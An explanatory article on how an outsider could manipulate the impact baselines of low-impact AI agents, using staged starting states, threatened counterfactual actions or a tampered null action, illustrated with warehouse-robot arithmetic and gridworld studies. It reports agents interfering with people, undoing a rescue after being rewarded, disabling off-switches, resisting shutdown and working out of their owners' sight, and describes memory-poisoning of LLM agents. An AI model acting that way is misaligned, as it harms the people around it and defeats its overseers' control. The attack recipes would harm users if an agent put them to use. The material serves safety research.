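# Manipulating Impact Baselines to Paralyze or Steer Low-Impact Agents

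## What is an impact baseline, and which parts of it can an outsider change?

A low-impact agent is an AI system that loses reward for changing the world more than its task requires. Measuring that change requires a baseline, which is a real or hypothetical state of the world that represents how things would be without the agent's actions. The further the actual world is from the baseline, the more reward the agent loses, and this loss is called the impact penalty.

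Impact baselines come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Their inventors were thinking of accidents, such as a robot knocking things over because nobody told it not to, and had less reason to consider people who might tamper with the baseline. Yet much of what determines a baseline lies outside the agent, such as the arrangement of a room or what other people are about to do. A person or system that controls some of these conditions (the attacker) can shift the baseline, or shift what follows when the agent departs from it, so that useful acts incur a large penalty or harmful ones incur none. Very little literature covers deliberate attacks of this kind, so most of them have to be deduced from the published definitions, which therefore need some care.

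### Why designers penalize side effects

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who did much of the early work, described the standard toy example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to cross a room, and a vase stands on the direct path. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the agent could have gone around it. If the designer rewards the agent only for reaching the far wall, the agent has no reason to avoid the vase.

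Language-model agents do similar things in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to drop one. The rate was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal. Many of those cases involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first; on clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed about 95% of tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing harm. That benchmark is designed to elicit this failure, so 37.0% is not an estimate of everyday performance. Neither benchmark tests impact penalties, but both show that an agent can complete its task and still cause side effects it should have avoided.

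A designer could write the vase into the reward. The trouble is that there are a great many vases. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide what a designer really wants into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The task part is fairly easy to foresee. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, and designers leave things out. But people have already arranged most places to suit themselves, so "don't change much" works as a rough stand-in for whatever the designer forgot. (That assumption fails if someone hostile did the arranging.)

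Hard rules are another option, but they are too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that an agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable could not make an omelette, since nobody can unbreak an egg. An agent that is only penalized for doing so can still break the eggs if the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

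### The penalty formula

At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s′, b)

Here s is the agent's current state, a is the action it takes, and s′ is the resulting state. r(s, a) is the reward for doing the task. The deviation measure d turns the difference between s′ and the baseline b into a number, and the weight β sets the penalty per unit of difference. A sensible β makes the penalty for breaking the vase larger than the reward for saving a few seconds, but keeps the penalty for breaking eggs smaller than the reward for making breakfast.

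*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives an older formula of the same form, U = u − μR, where u is the ordinary goal, R is the penalty and μ is its weight. The paper adds the condition that u should have an upper limit and R should have none, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact. This is sensible for safety, but it also implies that an attacker who can increase the penalty needs only a finite amount to cancel the value of the task.

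According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the side-effects literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging how well the agent performs. The baseline world can be a bad one, with a broken vase or a house on fire, and the agent is still penalized for departing from it.

### Three baselines and the null action

The simplest choice is the starting-state baseline, the world as it was when the agent was switched on. It requires no forecasting. But the world also changes without the agent, as when clock hands turn or people eat lunch, and the agent is penalized for those changes too. This gives it a reason to stop people or natural processes from changing things, which is called interference.

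The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. Lunch disappears in that world too, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. "Doing nothing" can mean two things, however. Armstrong and Levinstein meant that the AI was never turned on. They imagined a start signal with a tiny chance of failing, and compared the likely future if the signal arrives with the likely future if it does not. Later work mostly supposes that the agent is present but idle. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For example, a guard may behave differently when a robot is parked in the aisle than when the aisle is empty. With either version, the agent may also have reason to offset, meaning to undo the results of its own work to get back to the baseline.

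*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. This baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. It already includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the agent is penalized for each action once, when it takes it.

"Doing nothing" must be defined precisely before a computer can forecast its effects. Researchers therefore give the agent a null action, which stands for doing nothing and carries no penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

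Comparing single steps misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end. Right after the action, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the new baseline also includes the broken vase, so the agent is never penalized. An inaction rollout fixes this by forecasting what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at one future moment. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all future steps, giving later ones less weight, which also captures damage that occurs after any fixed cut-off.

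Rollouts can make safe plans look dangerous because the forecast assumes that the agent takes one action and then stops for good. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but, in the forecast, cannot prepare its landing.

### Counting losses, or counting every change

Once there are two worlds to compare, somebody has to decide what counts as a difference. Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, counts how many states have become harder to reach than from the baseline:

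d(s′, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the set S of all possible states. R(b; x) measures how easily the agent could reach x from the baseline b, and R(s′; x) measures how easily it can reach x from its actual state s′. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it cannot. In the discounted version, R shrinks as the number of steps needed to reach x grows. Breaking a vase makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases rules out far more states, so the penalty grows with the damage.

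Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of other goals that it is not pursuing, and penalizes changes in how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a now and then did its best for that goal. The symbol ∅ is the null action, so the stepwise inaction baseline is built into the formula. The full method also divides the sum by a scaling term. Surprisingly, the other goals need not be meaningful. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour in their small grid test worlds.

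The two formulas treat gains differently. The "max" in relative reachability discards gains and counts only losses, while the absolute value bars in AUP count both. Suppose a world has ten states, and the agent could reach eight of them from the baseline. After acting, it can reach seven of those eight, plus one that it couldn't reach before. Counting only losses gives 1/10, and counting all changes gives 2/10. Either rule works with either formula, so the designer can choose the rule separately.

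Turner and colleagues use an off-switch to show why an impact measure might penalize an agent for gaining options. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch can do much more than it could in the baseline. A loss-only measure doesn't penalize that gain. In their tests, the loss-only version of AUP disabled the switch, while the version that counted all changes, with rollouts, left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same split with the inaction baseline, but they also note that penalizing every change gives an agent less freedom to make things better.

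The off-switch example also illustrates how much rollouts can matter. Suppose the only other goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. After one null action, it could still disable the switch on the next step, so the one-step comparison yields a penalty of 1. The penalty is 1/(1 − γ) when the comparison is with actual shutdown, where the discount factor γ sets how quickly future reward loses value. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996 in their experiments, which would make this penalty 250.

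### What an attacker might control

Turner and colleagues explain that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the environment came to be in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes that somebody has already arranged the world well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will arrange it well, and the stepwise version assumes that people and processes keep rearranging it as the agent acts. They had a friendly environment in mind, but a hostile party can exploit these three assumptions, as well as the null action and the agent's own knowledge. The use of the five powers below as attacks by an outsider is deduced from the definitions.

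An attacker might control the state of the environment before the agent is switched on. The starting-state baseline uses that state for as long as the agent runs. The inaction baseline also depends on it, because the forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing starts from that state. The stepwise inaction baseline uses it directly only for the agent's first action.

An outsider can also change what would happen if the agent were idle. If an attacker arranges for an event to occur when the agent does nothing, that event becomes part of the inaction baseline. It also becomes part of the stepwise baseline if it would occur within the next step or the rollout. The event may never have to take place, because the idle world is hypothetical whenever the agent acts and the agent only needs to predict the event.

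An attacker who can watch the agent can also change what happens if it acts, by responding to the action. The response then appears in the actual state but not in the comparison world, where the agent did not act. As Krakovna put it on AXRP, any difference from the world where the agent does nothing counts as caused by the agent. That rule works well for an object such as a vase, but poorly for an opponent who can choose how to respond. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, a response that comes a step late becomes part of the next baseline, so the agent is not penalized for it. Armstrong and Levinstein dealt with a harmless version of this problem, in which people react to the AI's mere existence. They proposed sealing the AI in a box so that people could not see whether it was on, which keeps those reactions out of the comparison.

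An outsider may be able to tamper with the null action itself. In a simulation, the null action is one entry in a list of moves, but Krakovna conceded on AXRP that in the real world doing nothing "is not so well defined". It can also be very unsafe. Krakovna and colleagues observe that for a car on a winding road, the null action leads to a crash at almost any moment, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Suppose a robot's null action means sending no command, and a separate controller then decides whether the arm holds its load or lets go. Anyone who can edit that controller's settings can change the stepwise baseline. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids this by excluding the null action from the moves the agent can actually make. In the single-step version of that framework, the null action exists only in the penalty calculation,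 where it is defined to leave the world exactly as it is, so there is no physical default to corrupt. But in a world that changes by itself, this definition would penalize the agent for changes it did not make.

The last part is the agent's beliefs about all of this. No agent can directly observe the world in which it did nothing. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, stress that the agent works out both the baseline and the deviation from its own model of the world, which is bound to be imperfect. They worry that the agent might corrupt that model to "believe" its impact is low, and they found little research on the problem. An outsider could get a similar result without moving any objects, by feeding the agent a false delivery schedule or a doctored camera image. Nayebi makes the dependence explicit by computing the AUP penalty from the agent's beliefs about hidden states. The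 older experiments don't test this, because Krakovna and colleagues computed their baselines with a perfect model of the environment, as Turner and colleagues did for their planning agents, so those agents could not be wrong about what would happen if they did nothing.

### Forcing inaction and steering: a warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel. At the end of the job it loses 1 for each object that differs from the baseline, so β is 1 and the deviation measure is the number of changed objects. Moving a crate lowers its reward by 0.5 for the effort. Delivery changes only the parcel, which has left its shelf, so when nobody interferes the robot nets 10 − 1 = 9, against 0 for standing still. All three baselines give that result, provided nothing else in the warehouse moves and the delivery counts as a single action.

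The count is cruder than relative reachability or AUP because it treats a crate in a better place like a crate in a worse one, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Whenever moving a crate would make its position match the baseline, the robot loses 0.5 by moving it and avoids losing 1.

An attacker who wants the robot to do nothing must make every useful plan score below idling, so the extra penalty must fall more heavily on delivery than on idling. If an extra penalty of 12 applies to both plans, delivery scores −3 and idling −12, and the robot still delivers the parcel. If the penalty applies only to delivery, nine extra changed objects produce a tie, and a tenth lowers delivery's score to −1. Objects the robot can easily put back count for less.

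Something similar can happen without an attacker. Lindner and colleagues describe surroundings so sensitive that even ordinary movements have large and unpredictable consequences. Everything the agent might do then carries a heavy penalty, so it does nothing. The designer's most natural fix is to lower the penalty's weight until the agent moves again, but the penalty may then no longer prevent real harm. An attacker who deliberately made a workplace more sensitive could expect to create the same dilemma, though this too is an inference.

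The other aim is steering, which means getting the agent to keep working but in the way the attacker prefers. This requires a much smaller change than stopping it. Suppose the robot has two routes to the loading bay, each with a net score of 9. One extra changed object on the left-hand route lowers its score to 8, so the robot goes right. The attacker only had to lower one score by 1, whereas stopping the robot took a reduction of more than 9. Steering is also harder to notice because the robot still delivers its parcel, while a stopped robot soon attracts attention.

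## How can an agent that is compared with its starting state be exploited?

Because a starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for other people's changes as well as its own, whoever arranges the environment before the agent is switched on decides what it will preserve. If somebody later corrects a harmful arrangement, the agent has an incentive to undo the correction. Experiments have shown agents interfering with people and moving objects for this reason, but only in toy worlds without an attacker. The

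claim that an attacker could exploit this behaviour is a deduction from the baseline's definition.

### The Sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world called Sushi to test for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square each time the agent acts, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can walk around the dish or step onto its square, which takes the sushi off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, so the task reward favours neither.

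They trained agents with each baseline and several deviation measures, and scaled the results so that 1 meant leaving the sushi alone and 0 meant taking it away. With no impact penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With the inaction or stepwise inaction baseline, it scored close to 1. With the starting-state baseline, it scored 0, whether it used relative reachability or the AUP measure.

Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The agent could reach those states when it was switched on, so it is penalized for the meal unless it takes the dish away first. Under the other two baselines, the meal adds no penalty.

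Poor tuning doesn't explain the zero, because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for every penalty and kept whichever gave the best behaviour. The experiment is less informative about how strong the incentive is, since taking the dish had no downside for the agent. With the starting-state baseline, one deviation measure did avoid interference, because it penalizes only the difficulty of returning to the exact starting state, and the moving belt keeps that penalty at its maximum whatever the agent does.

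*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) reports a more destructive kind of interference. A robot had to reach a door in a room where a toy train moved along a track. When the researchers penalized the robot for changes from the room's starting features, it immediately stepped on the train and broke it. Breaking the train was also a change, but it stopped the train from continually moving away from its starting position.

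Naiff and Goel set the starting-state baseline aside because of interference. But it is simple, and in a separate test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left its off-switch alone under every penalty that used this baseline. Some safe-exploration methods also rely on it, training an agent to stay able to return to where it began.

### A blocked fire exit

Suppose the warehouse robot's shortest route to the loading bay runs through a fire exit, and an attacker stacks six crates in front of it before the robot is switched on. As before, the delivery alone nets 10 − 1. The robot loses 1 for each crate that ends up out of its starting position, 0.5 for the effort of moving a crate, and 2 for taking a detour.

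| Situation | What the robot does | Calculation | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit blocked | Clears the crates and goes through | 10 − 1 − 6 − 3 | 0 |
| Exit blocked | Leaves the crates and takes the detour | 10 − 1 − 2 | 7 |
| Colleague has cleared the exit | Goes through and accepts the change | 10 − 1 − 6 | 3 |
| Colleague has cleared the exit | Goes through, then rebuilds the blockade | 10 − 1 − 3 | 6 |

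At first the robot takes the detour and the exit stays blocked. If a colleague then clears the exit, the robot does best by carrying the parcel through and restacking the crates behind it. Even if it had to restack them first and then take the detour, it would net 4, which still beats 3.

Two crates would have been enough to divert the robot, since it loses 3 points by clearing two and only 2 by taking the detour. The other four strengthen its reason to rebuild, because with n crates, rebuilding scores n/2 points better than accepting the change. That reason disappears if putting a crate back takes more than 1 point of effort, so an attacker would choose obstacles that the robot can handle easily.

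Rewarding the robot for clearing the exit may not help. A bonus of 10 would exceed the 9 the robot loses in effort and penalty, for a net gain of 1. But if the robot receives the bonus as soon as the exit is clear, it can then put the crates back. Doing so takes another 3 in effort but reduces the penalty by 6, which raises the net gain to 4.

These figures depend on counting moved objects. The simplest version of relative reachability would not penalize a cleared exit, because the robot could still put the crates back. The attacker would then need to set up a situation that people can only change irreversibly, as when they eat the sushi. For example, if the colleague planned to have the crates pulped, the agent would have a reason to stop the colleague.

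### Agents that infer people's wishes

A more sophisticated agent could infer why the room looks the way it does. Shah and colleagues proposed this as an improvement on impact penalties, which also discourage changes that people want. Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that one person, Alice, has acted in the room for T steps before the robot arrives.

The robot knows how the room works and has a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. It starts with a guess at θ, a set of weights for how much Alice likes or dislikes each feature. It then works out how a person with those wishes would behave, allowing for some mistakes, and adds up the probability of every history that could have produced the room as it stands:

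p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

Here s₀ is the starting state, and the sum runs over all histories that end in it. The robot adjusts θ step by step to make s₀ as probable as possible, while favouring weights that seemed plausible beforehand. It then adds the resulting reward to the one its designer specified and acts on the total.

When the robot sees an intact vase in Alice's way, it concludes that she wants the vase intact. If she wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The robot can infer much less from dust on the vase, because dust settles regardless of what Alice wants. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that the method picks out whatever took Alice effort.

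Putting six crates in front of a fire exit takes effort, so the robot could treat them as strong evidence that people want the exit blocked. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how strong. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it 1,000 times likelier that people don't care about the exit than that they want it blocked. If they want it blocked, the chance of finding six crates there is one half. If they don't care, each crate has a one in ten chance of ending up there, so the chance of all six is one in a million. After seeing the crates, the robot should think it 500 times likelier that people want the exit blocked than that they don't care.

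The calculation leaves out the possibility of an attacker. If the robot had begun with a 1% suspicion that somebody hostile might block the exit, and had given six crates the same one-half chance in that case, it would have found hostility ten times as likely as a genuine wish. But the method of Shah and colleagues models only one person. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) list this as a limitation in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, because many people act at once in any realistic place. They were thinking of people whose plans constrain one another, but the same limitation would let the robot mistake an outsider's work for the user's. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as a choice that people made from all the possible starting states, but in a staged room the attacker made that choice.

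An agent that infers its reward from a staged state would first learn to leave things as they are. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias", meaning that the inferred reward tends to strongly favor the observed state.

If an agent infers what people want from its starting state, an attacker who arranges that state could also lead it to extend the arrangement. In one test by Shah and colleagues, a robot with no specified task found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice, the human in the test, wanted apples in the basket and began to harvest them, while an agent that was only penalized for departing from the starting state did nothing. By the same reasoning, a robot that finds crates at one fire exit might start stacking them at others, if its list of features includes crates at exits. If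 this deduction is right, inference would be more useful to an attacker than a plain penalty, which only gives the robot reasons to preserve or restore the starting state.

A staged starting state could also remove an object's protection. In another test, the vase stood far from Alice's route, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the intact vase and walked through it. An attacker could therefore move a valuable object away from people's usual paths before the robot is switched on. If the robot believed the object had always stood there, it would lose the evidence that people had been taking care to avoid it.

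Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere in changing environments because it also relies on the starting state. But in the toy train room, the robot knew that trains move by themselves, so it gave their position no weight and left the train alone. This is an advantage over a plain starting-state penalty, but it depends on distinguishing changes that happen by themselves from changes that people make. A robot using this method would still treat the placement of the crates as a person's work, and a colleague who moved them would seem to be spoiling it.

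Nobody appears to have published a test with a deliberately staged starting state. The closest experiment concerns language-model agents that keep memories of what their users like. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, had an attacking agent publish a post that quoted a conversation with its own user, who preferred a particular tool. Although the post openly identified its publisher, agents that read it stored the preference as their own user's and later chose the attacker's tool. The attack succeeded 92% of the time on average across five memory systems and six language models. A version that also tried to get agents to hand over private information succeeded 70% of the time.

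These agents attributed an outsider's preference to the person they served, and a staged room could lead a robot to make the same mistake. But the agents did so by misreading a quotation, while a robot would have to infer the preference from crates. The success rates therefore provide little evidence of how often a robot would make this mistake.

### Taking the snapshot later, or more than once

A designer might try to defeat staging by taking a new baseline snapshot after the colleague has cleared the exit. The clear exit then becomes the baseline, and the robot has no reason to rebuild. But an attacker who missed the first snapshot can now prepare for the second. Until the next snapshot, the robot is still penalized for whatever other people change. The new snapshot also removes the penalty for damage the robot has already done, since a vase it broke earlier is broken in the new baseline.

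Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020) in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. If a designer used the same schedule for starting-state snapshots, an attacker would know that each task reward triggers a new snapshot. At the extreme, the agent could compare every outcome with the current state. Alexander Turner, in a comment on the post, liked the idea but warned that it gives the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. An agent that is running and could stay on would incur a heavy penalty for letting someone switch it off.

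Designers can also vary what a wish-inferring agent assumes about the past. Shah and colleagues compared a robot that knew the room's earlier state with one that treated every earlier state as equally likely. The second robot put less weight on apples, because some might have been in the basket all along, but it still harvested them. Uncertainty would probably also weaken what a robot infers from the crates without removing the inference. Assuming that people had a long time to act could strengthen it. In their tests, this assumption made the robot's conclusions about what to leave alone stronger, because a vase that survives longer looks more deliberately protected. A robot that thinks people had weeks to remove the crates would conclude that they approved of the blockade, even if the attacker built it an hour before the robot was switched on.

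Averaging over several snapshots does more to hinder the attacker. Suppose the warehouse robot compares the final state with ten daily snapshots and receives the average penalty. If the crates block the exit in only one of them, clearing the exit carries a penalty of 0.6 and an effort of 3, while leaving it blocked carries a penalty of 5.4 and an effort of 2 for the detour, so the robot clears it. The attacker has to control five of the ten snapshots before the robot leaves the exit blocked, and eight before it rebuilds a blockade that a colleague has cleared.

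That protection depends on the snapshots being reasonably independent. Lindner, Shah and colleagues assume this when their method averages what it learns from several states, but if an attacker leaves the crates in place for a fortnight, they appear in all ten daily snapshots. Even snapshots that nobody has tampered with bring limited gains. When the researchers taught a simulated cheetah to run forwards, its average score rose from 4,591 with one snapshot to 6,917 with ten, but was 6,078 with fifty.

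Averaging also makes the robot slow to accept legitimate changes. Suppose the staff moved some crates to a better place yesterday, so that nine snapshots show the old arrangement and one shows the new. The robot receives a penalty of 0.9 for leaving a crate in its new place. Moving it back carries a penalty of only 0.1, plus 0.5 for effort, so the robot undoes the staff's work.

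## How can an agent that is compared with a world where it never acted be exploited?

Under an inaction baseline, the warehouse robot has no reason to rebuild the blockade at the fire exit. The colleague would have cleared the crates whether or not the robot was running, so the baseline includes a clear exit. But this baseline depends on what everyone else would do if the robot did nothing, and an attacker can control part of that. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack, so the attacks on the warehouse robot below are deductions from the baseline's definition, but researchers have published arguments about a similar attack on AI systems that answer questions.

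### Measuring the distance to a world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein begin with a long list of measurable facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions of these facts, if not billions, so that a powerful AI cannot do anything drastic without disturbing some of them. X stands for the event that the start signal arrives and the AI turns on, and ¬X for the event that the signal fails. One of their penalties is

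R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

V is one possible set of values for the whole list. P(V | X) is the probability of those values if the AI turned on, and P(V | ¬X) is their probability if it didn't. R is the largest gap between the two probabilities across all possible V.

To keep its penalty low, the AI must keep the world close to how it would be without the AI, and the designers hope that every outcome that close is safe. An attacker who changes what would happen without the AI therefore changes which outcomes the penalty allows.

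Suppose the list has only one entry, which is the aisle where a stack of crates stands. The crates are in aisle 1. If the AI never turns on, there is a 90% chance that an attacker will move them to aisle 2, and if it does turn on, the attacker will leave them alone. An AI that ignores the crates then has an R of 0.9. If it moves them to aisle 2 itself, R falls to 0.1. (It could get R down to zero by moving them with a probability of 90%.)

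People who build an AI want to use it, so the start signal will almost certainly arrive. But as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is, so P(V | ¬X) is the same whether the signal fails once in a hundred times or once in a billion. The attacker's plan for the world without the AI therefore keeps its full effect on the penalty, even though the attacker will almost never have to carry it out.

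### Six crates within reach, twelve out of reach

The warehouse robot uses the later version of the baseline, in which it is present but idle. Suppose an attacker will move six crates to another aisle if the robot stays idle, and will leave them alone if it works. If the robot only delivers its parcel, seven objects differ from the baseline, and it scores 10 − 1 − 6 = 3. If it also moves the six crates to the other aisle, it loses 3 points for effort, but the crates match the baseline, and it scores 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. Idling scores 0. The robot therefore scores highest by moving the crates for the attacker.

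The attack works only because the attacker's decision to move the crates depends on what the robot does. If the attacker had planned to move them anyway, the crates would have moved in both worlds, and the robot could have delivered its parcel for the usual 9.

An attacker can get quite a lot of labour this way. With n crates, delivering and moving them all nets 9 − n/2 points, so the robot still prefers working to idling with 17 crates and becomes indifferent only at 18. As at the fire exit, this works only if each crate takes less than 1 point of effort to move.

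For the second case, suppose the attacker will move twelve crates in a locked cage only if the robot stays idle. The robot cannot enter the cage, so if it makes the delivery, it cannot move those crates to match the baseline. Delivering scores 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 and idling scores 0, so the robot stays idle.

In the first case, the robot works, and nobody finds out whether the attacker would have moved anything. In the second, the robot stays idle, and the attacker must either move twelve crates or reveal that the plan was a bluff. If the robot uses the expected number of mismatched objects, both attacks work only if it thinks the attacker is more than 75% likely to follow through, and convincing it of that may be hard.

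This also works only if the attacker would have the plan in the world where the robot does nothing. A rival who turns hostile only after watching the robot work would have no such plan in that world and so could not influence the baseline. An attacker who would have been hostile anyway doesn't need access to the warehouse before the robot is switched on, unlike the attacker who stacked crates at the fire exit.

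### The Vase experiment

An agent that moves crates to match an idle world changes things it would otherwise have left alone. The same baseline can also lead an agent to undo its own task. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Vase, where a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a drop. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each run lasts 20 steps. The score is 1 if the agent saves the vase and 0 if it lets the vase break.

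An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98. An agent with the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability scored 0. It took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back, and the belt carried it over the edge.

The vase breaks in the world where the agent never acts, so saving it departs from the baseline, and the agent loses a little reward at every remaining step. By then it has already collected the reward of 50 and cannot lose it, so it gains nothing by keeping the vase safe. Lowering the penalty weight didn't help, since the best score was 0 at every weight that Krakovna and colleagues tried. The agent lost no reward for moving in this environment, so even a tiny penalty was worth avoiding.

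The starting-state and stepwise inaction baselines did not cause offsetting here with any deviation measure. With the inaction baseline, every penalty that counted all changes led the agent to put the vase back. Relative reachability avoided this when it counted only losses and ignored how long states take to reach. An agent that has saved the vase can still break it later, so by that measure saving it removes none of the agent's options and leaves nothing to offset.

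The same version of relative reachability would probably defeat the six-crate attack, because the robot could still put the crates wherever the attacker would have put them. It would not defeat the twelve-crate attack, because the robot cannot reach any state where the caged crates have moved. Krakovna and colleagues rank this version, paired with the inaction baseline, among the best combinations in their main tests, although it is also one of the combinations with which the agent disabled the off-switch.

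### Staging a rescue that the agent will undo

An attacker could recreate the situation that the researchers set up in the gridworld when they put the vase on the belt. Suppose the attacker diverts a pallet of eight boxes towards a baling press, and the robot earns 10 as soon as it pulls the pallet clear. If the robot leaves the boxes safe, it is penalized 8 because the press crushes all eight in the idle world, so it nets 10 − 8 = 2. If it pushes the pallet back, it loses only 0.5 for the effort and nets 9.5. The impact penalty therefore leads the robot to destroy the boxes after pulling them out, when it would otherwise have foiled the attack. Its task record still shows a successful rescue.

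*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes a much larger case with no attacker. An AI that cures cancer while keeping the world close to how it would be if the AI had stayed idle might try to hold the annual number of deaths constant, which would mean killing about as many people as it had saved.

A designer can change when the robot gets its reward. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, instead of once for taking it off the belt, so that the agent stops earning the reward if it breaks the vase. If the warehouse robot keeps its reward of 10 only while the boxes are intact, leaving them safe still nets 2, and pushing them back nets −0.5.

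But the attacker can put twelve boxes on the pallet. Saving them now nets 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot does nothing and the press crushes all twelve. The more the attacker threatens to destroy, the less likely the robot is to prevent it. The designer could raise the reward, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects along the way.

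Removing the incentive to offset altogether also has a drawback, because people often want an agent to tidy up after itself. Vika gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. In the idle world the door stays shut, so an agent with the inaction baseline has a reason to close it on the way out. A burglar could exploit this by having an accomplice ready to prop the door open if the agent stays at home. The door would then be open in the baseline, which gives the agent a reason to leave it open.

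Some recent work avoids the inaction baseline because of its known problems. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes it as more reasonable than the starting-state baseline but uses the stepwise version.

### What would people do without this AI?

The idle world is harder to define than the warehouse example suggests. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal failed, the designers would probably try again. The world "without" the AI would then contain the same AI a few minutes later, doing much the same things, so the comparison would miss most of its impact. The designers might also decide that the design was faulty and build a different AI, in which case the baseline would depend on what that AI did.

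An attacker could exploit this by tampering with the replacement. Suppose the attacker adds an instruction to the job list of the warehouse's standby robot, so that if the main robot stands idle, the standby delivers the parcel and also moves six crates. The main robot no longer loses anything for moving the parcel, because the parcel leaves its shelf in both worlds. It nets 10 − 6 = 4 if it leaves the crates alone and 10 − 3 = 7 if it moves them, so it moves them. The attacker has made no threat, and the plan is believable because it looks like an ordinary backup arrangement.

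Designers could replace the idle AI with a better-defined baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to judge performance against an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. If a designer used that agent as an impact baseline instead, an attacker could shift the baseline by misleading the human who would have made the decisions.

Another option is to write the default into a contract. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an AI agent for the risk of each action, much as an insurer would. The charge depends on how much riskier the action is than a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The contract fixes the default in advance so that an operator cannot later choose whichever default makes the charge smallest.

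This is one of the few published designs that treat the comparison point as something an adversary might want to choose. Chen's adversary is the agent's operator, though, and an outsider could exploit the baseline differently. Even if the warehouse defined idleness as standing in a particular parking bay, the attacker could plan to move the crates whenever the robot stands there, because the contract fixes the robot's default behavior but not how other people respond to it.

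### Publicity as impact

The attacks so far change the world in which the robot does nothing, but publicity changes the world in which it acts. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI has done something, and that this could affect economic policy or the future of AI development. An AI that foresees this would expect even a small action to have a large impact, so there might be no penalty weight at which it does something useful and modest.

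That example involves ordinary public curiosity, but anyone with an audience could create the same problem deliberately. Suppose a campaigner promises to put a poster on each of twelve noticeboards if the robot makes a delivery. Paper posters are easier to move than twelve crates in a locked cage. If the penalty covers the noticeboards, delivery nets 10 − 1 − 12 = −3, and the robot stays idle.

A campaigner could also steer the robot by publicizing only some of its work. If the posters go up only when a security camera records the delivery, the robot still nets 9 on a route the cameras don't cover. An attacker could use this to get the robot to work out of its owner's sight. Arbital mentions a case with a similar incentive but no attacker, in which an AI paints cars pink and then interferes with people's vision so that they don't notice.

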